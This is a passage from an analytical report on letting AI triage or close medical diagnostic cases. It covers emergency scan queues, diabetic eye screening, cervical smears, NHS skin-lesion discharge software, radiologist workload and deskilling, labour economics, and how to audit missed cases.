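|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 min | 1 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| 50% | 10 min | 1 min | 12 min | 8 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 2 min | 49 min | 36 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 2 min | 111 min | 82 min |

The software saves little time in a quiet department because there is almost no queue. It saves the most time where the radiologist can barely keep up, but that is also where it does the most harm to the emergencies it fails to flag. When the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, one emergency in twenty waits 21 minutes longer than it would without the software. Adding a second radiologist reduces the benefit, because the wait without software falls from 40 minutes to 18 even if each radiologist is still busy 80% of the time.

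Flagging more scans also reduces the time saved. If specificity were 50% instead of 89%, the software would flag more than half of all scans. At a load of 80%, flagged patients would then wait nearly 8 minutes, an unflagged emergency patient would wait 79 minutes, and the average time saved would fall from 36 minutes to 29. Flagging every scan would save no time.

Radiologists' habits can reduce the time saved as much as a poor product does. Some finish the scan they are reading before they open a flagged one. With the original accuracy and a load of 80%, flagged patients then wait over 9 minutes, and the average saving is again about 29 minutes. In the model, flags appear instantly, but in the US health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, nearly all alerts reached the typical radiologist after they had opened the scan, too late to shorten the wait.

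Measured time savings vary as widely as the model predicts. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The original wait of more than eight hours suggests that these scans were in a routine queue, where nobody expected an emergency. The review reports much smaller savings for strokes caused by a blockage in a large artery. The treatment team was alerted 22 minutes sooner, and the time between the patient's arrival and doctors reaching the artery fell by 23 minutes.

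A randomised trial found a smaller effect on stroke treatment. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), four US stroke centres switched on the detection software in random order. Across 243 patients, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival when the software was on. The software also sent alerts to the team's phones, so part of the gain may have come from faster communication rather than earlier reading of the scans.

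It is harder to show that patients do better. Thompson and colleagues use an earlier finding that for every 15 minutes sooner stroke patients are treated, 3.9% of them end up with less disability. At that rate, saving 36 minutes would help about 9%, but only if the reading queue is what delays treatment.

Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022), in *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, reported shorter stays for patients with brain bleeds and lung clots after a hospital introduced triage software. They compared these patients with three control groups, including people with hip fractures, which helps to rule out a general trend towards shorter stays but not the effect of other changes in the care of bleeds and clots. Goldsmith-Pinkham's team found no clear change in mortality, as one would expect if the software hardly changed the order in which scans were read.

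### Diabetic eye screening: deciding in the primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any loss of sight, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations. Software can make the referral decision where patients already go for their diabetes care. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes. If it finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to assess, staff retake them, dilating the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient if that fails.

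No clinician interprets the photographs at this stage, so the referral decision is fully automated. The wider workflow is only partly automated, because a specialist examines everyone the software refers.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was the first such product to get FDA authorisation, in 2018. The supporting evidence is in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites whose staff had no previous experience of retinal photography. Compared with an independent reading centre's assessment of more detailed images of the same eyes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

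The remaining 4%, whose photographs are too poor to grade, affect the number of referrals. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild disease. The software correctly refers 84 people and wrongly refers 80, and another 40 go to the specialist because their photographs are ungradable. Of these 204 referrals, 88 are for people with disease. If 20% of people had ungradable photographs, there would be 337 referrals, but only 90 would be for people with disease.

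A rate that high is realistic. When Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed Google's retinal software in Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 21% of 1,838 images failed its quality check. Nurses often had to take the photographs in overly bright rooms. Some rejected images were only slightly blurred, but the patients still faced a trip to another hospital for an examination they might not have needed. A stricter quality check makes the software look more accurate on the images that pass, but it also sends more patients to specialists. Anyone comparing products should therefore count ungradable patients as referrals.

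False alarms burden the specialist in the same way, and in the Singapore cost comparison they were enough to make full automation more expensive than partial automation. But that programme already had human graders for everyone, while for many patients elsewhere the alternative to the software is no examination at all.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist, plus some education about why the examination mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. The AI gave 25 of the 81 people in its group an abnormal result, and 16 of those 25 then saw a specialist.

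At these attendance rates, an imperfect test can find more disease than a perfect one. If a specialist's examination finds all disease but only 22% of patients attend, it finds 22% of the disease. If the software has the 87% sensitivity measured in adults and 64% of those it refers attend, about 56% of the people with disease reach a specialist. Missed appointments cause the largest remaining loss, so a clinic that wants to find more disease would probably gain more from helping patients keep their appointments than from buying slightly better software.

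### Cervical smears: choosing where the screener looks

Laboratories left some slides unread long before deep learning. A cervical smear can contain tens of thousands of cells, with only a few abnormal, and a trained screener traditionally searched the whole slide under a microscope. Two kinds of automation reduced this work in the US from around 2000.

The AutoPap system, later called FocalPoint, ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The laboratory could archive the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, without anyone looking at them. People read the rest, and at least 15% of the slides they found normal were read a second time.

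The ThinPrep Imaging System left a human screener to report every slide. It picked 22 small areas on each slide, called fields of view, and moved the microscope to them in turn. If all 22 looked normal, the screener reported the slide as normal. If anything looked suspicious, the screener had to examine the whole slide. The 22 fields are a strict shortlist of places, with the same weakness as a strict shortlist of diagnoses. If the abnormal cells are outside the fields and nothing inside the fields looks suspicious, even a perfect screener will report the slide as normal.

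*Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a large British trial of 73,266 samples from women attending routine screening in Greater Manchester. The researchers randomly assigned samples either to manual reading alone or to both manual and automation-assisted reading. The assisted method was 8% less sensitive for the precancerous changes that need treatment, so if manual reading finds 79% of them, assisted reading finds about 73%. Screeners got through many more slides with the assisted method, but specificity barely improved, and the researchers advised against using it for primary screening.

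The slides that the system would have archived accounted for little of this loss. Among women attending routine screening, leaving those slides unread would have missed less than 1% of the serious changes. Most of the missed disease was therefore probably on slides that a screener viewed only in part. Having a person look at every case is not necessarily safer than letting the software close some cases without review, if the person sees only the parts that the software selects.

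Faster reading created another risk, which US regulators addressed with workload limits. Federal rules had already capped manual screening at 100 slides per person per day. The FDA's 2010 guidance explained how to count slides toward that cap when screeners look at selected fields. A slide counts as half if the screener sees only those fields, and as one and a half if a full examination follows. If a quarter of slides need the full examination, the average slide counts as 0.75 and the daily limit is 133 slides.

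These figures are maximums, not targets, and a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day. Most countries have no comparable rule for radiology services that use AI to shorten reading lists. A manager can use the time saved to assign each reader more cases, and accuracy may then fall below the level measured in a trial.

In many countries a different test now does most of this sorting. Laboratories first test the sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and examine the cells only if the virus is present. The great majority of samples then need no reading by a person or by image software. A service planning to automate image reading should also consider whether a cheaper test could make most readings unnecessary.

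### Skin lesions: discharge without a dermatologist

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) now lets software discharge some patients whom a family doctor has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. The software is DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, describes how cases are routed. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven types, choosing the most serious if it has features of several. A benign label ends the urgent referral. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the images and decides what happens next.

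About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible, for example because hair obscures them or they are on the palms, on the soles or under a nail. Patients with these lesions go to a dermatologist by another route. Discharged patients are advised to keep watching the lesion and to return if it changes.

Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so the potential saving is large. But 6% is about ten times the rate in breast screening, which makes each discharge riskier. According to the company's own monitoring data, reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. If so, 50 of every 10,000 discharged patients have cancer, whereas radiologists in the German breast programme's control group found about 2 cancers per 10,000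 low-risk mammograms. The comparison overstates the difference in harm, because many skin cancers are basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread.

An independent hospital study found more missed cancers, though from a small sample. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England, from November 2024. A dermatologist at the trust checked every discharge that the software proposed. The dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions with an AI diagnosis, discharged 231 of the patients and called in 80. Of those 80, 35 had a biopsy, and four had a cancer that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas.

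Four in 311 is 1.3%, more than twice the company's figure, but with so few cancers the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3%. The 1.3% could also be an underestimate, because the 231 patients the dermatologists discharged did not have biopsies.

Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second reading by its own dermatologist, so the study's 311 reviews would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer found. The extra appointments are a bigger burden. The reviews brought in 80 patients to find four cancers, and 20 appointments per cancer use up much of the capacity that the software was meant to free. At two other trusts, according to NICE, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, a rate that removes nearly half of the saving.

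Other accuracy figures in the study need careful interpretation. On lesions that a dermatologist had considered worth a biopsy, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. This sample leaves out the clearly harmless lesions, which are easiest to classify. The dermatologists' sensitivity is based on the diagnosis they listed first, although they had sent all of these lesions for biopsy.

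DERM's seven errors include three cancers that it labelled as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer. DERM forwards lesions with that label, so all three patients saw a dermatologist. Only the other four patients would have been sent home, and if only those cases count as errors, DERM forwarded about 97% of the cancers in the sample. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a service might give actinic keratoses low priority, which matters because one of the three mislabelled cancers was an invasive melanoma.

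Whether the software is as good as the service it replaces depends on the service. NICE cites one study in which DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97%, with almost the same specificity. In another, DERM was about as sensitive as dermatologists who saw patients in person, but it correctly cleared only 45% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77%. DERM is therefore most likely to save time where overloaded dermatologists already work from photographs, but NICE is unsure whether it is better value there than a well-run photographic service without AI.

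Some of the time saved may also be offset by extra appointments elsewhere. DERM recognises only a limited set of benign lesions and does not diagnose conditions such as inflamed skin. A dermatologist would often have diagnosed and treated patients with conditions it cannot diagnose at the urgent appointment. If the AI discharges them, they may need to go back to their family doctor and join the routine queue.

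NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years of conditional use while the company and hospitals gather more evidence. An earlier draft had recommended only further research. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. They require a health professional to review cases from people with black or brown skin. In one of the main studies 1% of participants had black skin, and in another none did. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to start with a second reader for every patient and to let the software discharge patients on its own once they are confident in how the service runs locally.

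Use of DERM is growing faster than the independent evidence on it. Stanciuc reports that 25 NHS trusts already had DERM in October 2026, when Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would start using it. The company expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment. The three-year rollout is due to end in autumn 2029. NICE's evidence period ends in 2028 if it began with publication, so the region could be in the middle of its rollout when NICE decides whether to recommend routine use.

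### Who confirms a result, and how a miss comes to light

The table describes the usual rule in each setting. Local services may add a second reader.

| Setting | What the AI closes | What it forwards | Who confirms | How a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Images with no abnormality, where the law allows | All other images | A radiologist, for forwarded images only | Symptoms persist, or a later scan shows the disease |
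| Emergency CT | Nothing | Every scan, with flagged ones first | A radiologist | The radiologist reaches the scan, later than without the software |
| Diabetic eye screening | Negative results, until the next yearly test | Positive results and ungradable images | An eye specialist, if the patient attends | The next yearly test, or loss of sight |
| Cervical smears | The lowest-ranked slides, or the parts of a slide outside the selected fields | Other slides, or the selected fields | A screener, then a pathologist if cells look abnormal | A later screening test, or symptoms |
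| Skin lesions | Lesions with a benign label | Suspected cancers and pre-cancers | A dermatologist, with a biopsy if needed | The patient sees the lesion change and returns |

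## The work that remains for people

Software that closes most of a service's cases usually saves a smaller share of the staff's time, because the cases it closes are the quick ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 6,000 easy examinations at 20 seconds each and 4,000 others at 60 seconds each. The easy ones take 33 hours and the others take 67. If the AI closes all the easy ones, it removes 60% of the cases but only a third of the reading time.

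### How much time the software saves

The gap was smaller in the German programme PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. If radiologists had not read the 59% of examinations tagged as normal, they would have saved about 46% of their reading time. With the same reading times, AITIC's 64% cut in the number of readings would save about half of the time.

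The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group. The normal tag may have led radiologists to read faster. If so, a service that shows the tag already gets part of the time saving before it closes any cases.

Reading is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. They allowed one minute per reading, although the measured average was 41 seconds, to avoid underestimating the work. On that basis, screen-reading took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save 4.5%. Even full automation, with a labour substitution ratio of 100%, would save no more than 9%.

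Most of the remaining time goes to patients with symptoms, consensus meetings and the assessment of recalled women. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall, so one extra recall takes as much time as 60 readings. Replacing one reader saves about 4,100 hours a year across Norway, but a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 4.9% would use up all of those hours. At the measured reading time of 41 seconds, replacing a reader saves less time, and a rise to 4.3% would use it up.

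Cutting the recall rate to 2.0% would save 2.4 person-years, compared with 3.3 for removing a reader. Recalls rose in AITIC, and based on the Norwegian time estimates, about 220 extra recalls would offset a third of the 660 hours saved on reading. A service that measures only reading time would miss this added work.

Studies of other kinds of imaging have had mixed results. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, found 33 studies that measured how long tasks took, and 67% of them reported a saving. But when they pooled comparable results from 12 studies in three meta-analyses, they found no significant effect. In most workflows they reviewed, the AI acted as a second reader, which removes no human readings. The pooled result is therefore a reason for caution about whether AI assistance saves time, but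 it is little evidence about letting AI close cases on its own.

### The time it takes to check flags

AI assistance can even add work for radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says this is because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which falsely flagging a head scan for bleeding in the brain lengthened the median reading by 1 minute 14 seconds. If software wrongly flags 11% of healthy scans, as the typical triage product in Thompson's queueing model does, that adds an average of about 8 seconds per healthy scan. The delay is small, but the software has to save at least as much time elsewhere to avoid slowing reading overall.

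Few users notice such a saving. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with similar software. Only seven said it had reduced their reading time, and 22 agreed that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Specialists in brain imaging were more critical, with 12 of 23 agreeing. But 23 of the 65 thought the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, which could be worth some extra time. The survey collected opinions and did not time the radiologists' work.

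An AI flag can also take up a colleague's time. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed hospital staff in Glasgow before and after the introduction of software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. One radiologist described asking a colleague to check X-rays of young patients only because the AI had flagged them as abnormal. The radiologist would otherwise have reported them as normal.

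The value of checking flags depends on how much disease it finds. In the Scottish GEMINI study, senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations that the AI had flagged after ordinary reading. de Vries and colleagues report that about 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. At that speed, two or three reviewers per examination would have taken 44 to 66 hours in total to find the 11 cancers that the reviews detected, or four to six hours per cancer. That is somewhat more than the roughly 3.4 hours per cancer for ordinary double reading in the same study, but far less than the 60 or so hours that two radiologists would have needed to find each cancer the AI had missed among the low-risk examinations in AITIC.

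### A harder list of cases

The PRAIM counts also show how a radiologist's list would change if the software closed every examination tagged as normal. The table covers the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and assumes radiologists would handle the rest as they did in the study.

| | All examinations | After closing those tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per reading | 50 seconds | 67 seconds |
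| Sent to consensus | 12.4% | 23.0% |
| Recalled | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Cancer | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Nearly one in four of the examinations left for radiologists would go to a consensus meeting, instead of one in eight. The total number of meetings would fall by only 25%, and recalls by 16%. If the Norwegian figures changed by these percentages, reading would fall from 6.5 person-years to 3.5, consensus from 2.9 to 2.2 and recall assessment from 6.2 to 5.2. Closing 59% of the examinations would save about 30% of the screening work and 7% of the radiologists' total work. Assessing recalled women, which involves more contact with patients and more difficult decisions, would replace reading as the largest part of the screening job.

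Targets based on the number of cases stop making sense once the easy cases are gone. The radiologist in the first example reads 100 examinations an hour, at an average of 36 seconds each, but can read only 60 an hour without the easy ones. A manager who keeps the old target leaves 36 seconds for examinations that need an average of 60. US rules for cervical smears avoid part of this problem by giving more weight to slides that need a full examination.

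Pay can create the same pressure. Many US practices link salaries to relative value units, a measure of billed work. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that these units do not account for a case's complexity. A radiologist who earned the same amount for every examination would earn 40% less per hour after losing the easy ones, and would have a strong reason to hurry or to oppose the software.

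It is unclear whether a harder list is also more tiring. Parikh and Lexa argue that normal examinations remind radiologists what healthy anatomy looks like, and that a day of only complex cases could be stressful. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no data for it. A list with more cancers could also hold a reader's attention better, as experiments on the prevalence effect suggest.

The available studies measure burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism caused by long-term stress at work, and their results conflict. Parikh and Lexa describe a national survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which 40.9% of those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who did not. The association was stronger among radiologists who used AI more, and those who also had a high workload or disliked the software had an even higher risk. A second Chinese survey found less burnout among radiologists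 who had used AI for longer.

Both surveys questioned people at a single point in time, so neither can show how AI affected them. Overworked departments may be more likely to buy AI, and radiologists who burn out may leave before they become long-term users. Neither survey compared the same readers before and after AI took over their easy cases. A service that plans to let AI close cases could collect this evidence by recording errors and reading times by hour of the shift, starting several months before the change.

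### Keeping skills that people use less

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation in industrial plants and aircraft can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators usually also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but operators lose the practice that maintained their skill because the machine now handles normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

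The argument applies most directly to full automation. If nobody has read a mammogram for five years, a screening service has no one to take over when the software fails. Under partial automation, radiologists still read every day but lose contact with one kind of case. The service also needs spare capacity. In the first example, an outage would suddenly increase reading time by 50%, from 67 hours to 100. Postponing routine screening for a week is usually safe, but emergency departments cannot wait.

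The first direct evidence that doctors' skills decline after they use AI came from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that, in late 2021, introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others.

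The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and attentive without AI once they are used to its help.

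Other explanations are hard to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. It also has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

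Two details in the results add to the doubt. Even with the software on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors reached before they had AI. Deskilling could explain this if it lowered detection by more than the software raised it, but a change in patients or time pressure would also lower the rates both with and without the software. Much of the drop in the rate without AI came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Unusually high rates also tend to fall in the next period without any loss of skill, an effect called regression to the mean.

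A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no lasting decline in how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
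| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers took it away, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, adjusting for differences between patients. But the results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

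The two results can also both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it throughout the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The loss would then not be permanent, but doctors at a hospital that uses AI most of the time would still be less skilled on the day the software fails.

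In both studies the AI assisted doctors who still did every examination. Neither study shows what happens when software decides the easy cases and experts read the rest without help. They would keep practising on difficult cases, but they could lose their sense of how varied healthy images are and start to recall too many people. No breast screening trial has tested this.

### Training new experts

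Trainees have more to lose than experienced readers when AI removes routine cases, because they learn what normal looks like from those cases. But they would learn about cancer faster from the forwarded list, which is shorter and leaves out the most clearly normal examinations. With the PRAIM figures, 5,000 examinations from an unsorted list include about 32 cancers, while 5,000 from the forwarded list include about 78.

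A service can use those examinations for teaching. It could mix 500 closed cases into a trainee's list, and reading them at 39 seconds each would take less than six hours. If the cases come from an earlier screening round, the service will know which women later developed cancer, so it can give the trainee better feedback than ordinary work provides.

Working with AI assistance does not replace this practice for trainees. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with the software, but they did not clearly keep the improvement. The software pointed out growths without necessarily teaching the doctors to find them on their own. People who see few cases may also find it hard to disagree with the AI. One Glasgow radiologist told Steel's team that some colleagues had arranged CT scans based on the AI's report without looking at the X-ray for long enough. The radiologist thought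 they lacked confidence because they read too few chest X-rays.

### Whether automation raises or lowers the demand for experts

Time savings affect jobs as well as working days. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, argues that the effect on workers reverses when machines go from doing part of a task to doing all of it. Growiec's model has a task with two steps, both of which are necessary. In radiology, these could be searching an image and deciding what to do about a finding. Leaving out some scaling constants, the output of the whole task is

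T = [πT₁^ε + (1 − π)T₂^ε]^(1/ε), with ε < 0

T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of work on the two steps, and π is the weight of the first. A negative ε means that extra work on one step cannot fully make up for too little on the other. With equal weights and ε = −1, the formula becomes 2 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂).

| | T₁ (search) | T₂ (decision) | Output | Gain from adding 0.1 to T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
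| AI searches, people decide | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.16 |
| AI does both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |

When AI multiplies only the searching by ten, human decisions become the bottleneck. A little extra human work is then worth more than three times as much as before, so employers compete for it and wages rise. Output can't exceed 2, however much more the AI searches. Once AI can also make the decisions, that limit disappears, output can keep growing, and the value of extra human work falls back. In Growiec's model, workers' share of income rises towards 100% under partial automation and falls towards zero under full automation.

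Growiec's partial automation requires a human step in every unit of output, so it is narrower than the kinds that diagnostic services use. It covers an AI that gives an expert a shortlist, but not one that closes cases, because those cases need no human step. A service whose AI closes 60% of its cases therefore combines Growiec's two scenarios, partial and full automation.

The model also assumes that the economy can use all the extra output. A national screening programme invites a fixed number of women, so faster reading reduces the hours it needs. A hospital with a long waiting list can use the time saved to scan more patients. Whether partial automation creates or removes work for radiologists depends heavily on which situation they are in.

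David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add that automation's effects on pay and employment depend on which tasks it removes. If software takes over the tasks that need little expertise, the rest of the job becomes more demanding. Fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in about four decades of US data. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks kept the harder problems, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. The inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their work, and their pay fell while their numbers rose.

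Letting AI close easy mammogram cases resembles the accounting clerks' case, because the radiologists who remain would do harder work. Automated screening for diabetic eye disease is closer to the inventory clerks' case, because clinic staff without specialist training can provide the test. The same software can raise the value of one group's expertise and reduce the need for another's.

Firm data fit the idea that workers move to the tasks AI leaves them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI in US firms between 2010 and 2023. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average. At the same average exposure, demand held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. Firms that used AI also became more productive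 and hired more people overall, so the total effect on employment was small.

Norwegian breast radiologists are a good example of concentrated exposure. Screen-reading takes 9% of their time, and they have plenty of other work to move to. A company that employs people only to read screening images would be much more vulnerable. But the firm data end in 2023, before models arrived that can do a much wider range of tasks. As AI affects more of each job, workers have fewer unaffected tasks to move to, so the small overall effect may not last.

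### What has happened to radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The shortage of radiologists has continued. In its 2024 workforce census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the UK had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed and predicted that the shortfall would reach 39% by 2029. The number of radiologists grew by 4.7% that year, but demand for CT and MRI scans grew by about 8%. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported rising imaging use and radiologist workloads in the United States.

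Pay has risen too. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 10%. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

These figures refute Hinton's timetable, but they are weak evidence about how employment will change when AI closes cases. Most AI products in radiology reorder the queue or assist the reader, which doesn't remove any readings. Demand for scans also grew for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population. The figures fit Growiec's prediction for partial automation, but they would look much the same if AI had had no effect. A fairer test would compare reader hours and hiring in screening programmes that start letting AI close cases with those in similar programmes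 that don't.

Staff shortages elsewhere in the department can also limit the gains from software that reads images faster, because patients still have to wait for someone to take the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, at 600.

Hospitals may not hire even when they are short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes* describes an appeal to the British government over radiology departments and cancer centres that could not recruit. Where a hospital has frozen hiring, the time AI saves may go towards covering an empty post, and the remaining radiologists may get no relief. If the hospital also expects them to check the AI's work or teach trainees, it has to set aside hours for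 that before using the saved time for new cases.

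## Checking the cases that nobody reads

A service that lets AI close cases can easily count those cases and the reading time saved. Counting the mistakes is much harder, because a cancer in a closed case usually stays hidden until the woman notices a symptom or attends her next screen.

### Verification bias

Checking the AI only on cases that experts have read gives a biased result, because the AI chose which cases they read and so which ones have a confirmed diagnosis. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects whether doctors find out if the patient has the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a set level, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

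*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the AI closed 6,000 examinations, including two from people with cancer, and forwarded the rest. Because the AI flagged every forwarded case, measuring it on those cases alone gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Across all 10,000 people, the figures are 96.7% and 60.3%.

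Reading a random sample of the closed cases removes the bias, but a small sample gives very unstable results. Suppose an expert reads 5% of the 6,000 closed examinations and counts each one twenty times. There is a 90% chance that the sample includes neither of the two cancers among them, in which case the estimated sensitivity stays at 100%. If it includes one, that cancer counts as 20 and the estimate drops to 74%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* also found in simulations that corrections work poorly when a test misses few cases, which is true of any AI good enough to close examinations.

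More advanced statistics can't replace the random sample. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes new corrections, but these still assume that verified and unverified patients with the same test result are alike. Random selection makes that assumption true, but it may be false if doctors choose which closed cases to check.

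### Introducing closure in stages

A service can measure misses much better if people go on reading most of the low-risk cases at first:

1. Run the AI silently. It scores every case, but nobody sees the scores, and experts read everything as before.
2. Set the threshold on these local data, using the number of diseased cases that experts found at each score.
3. Close a small share of the cases below the threshold, such as a random tenth, and keep reading the rest.
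4. Increase that share gradually, but always have experts read a random sample of the closed cases. This is the audit.
5. Link every closed case to later diagnoses, for example through a cancer registry.
6. Decide in advance which results will return all cases to human reading.

The first step is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British health service. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the software's results, and the team used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the formal safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

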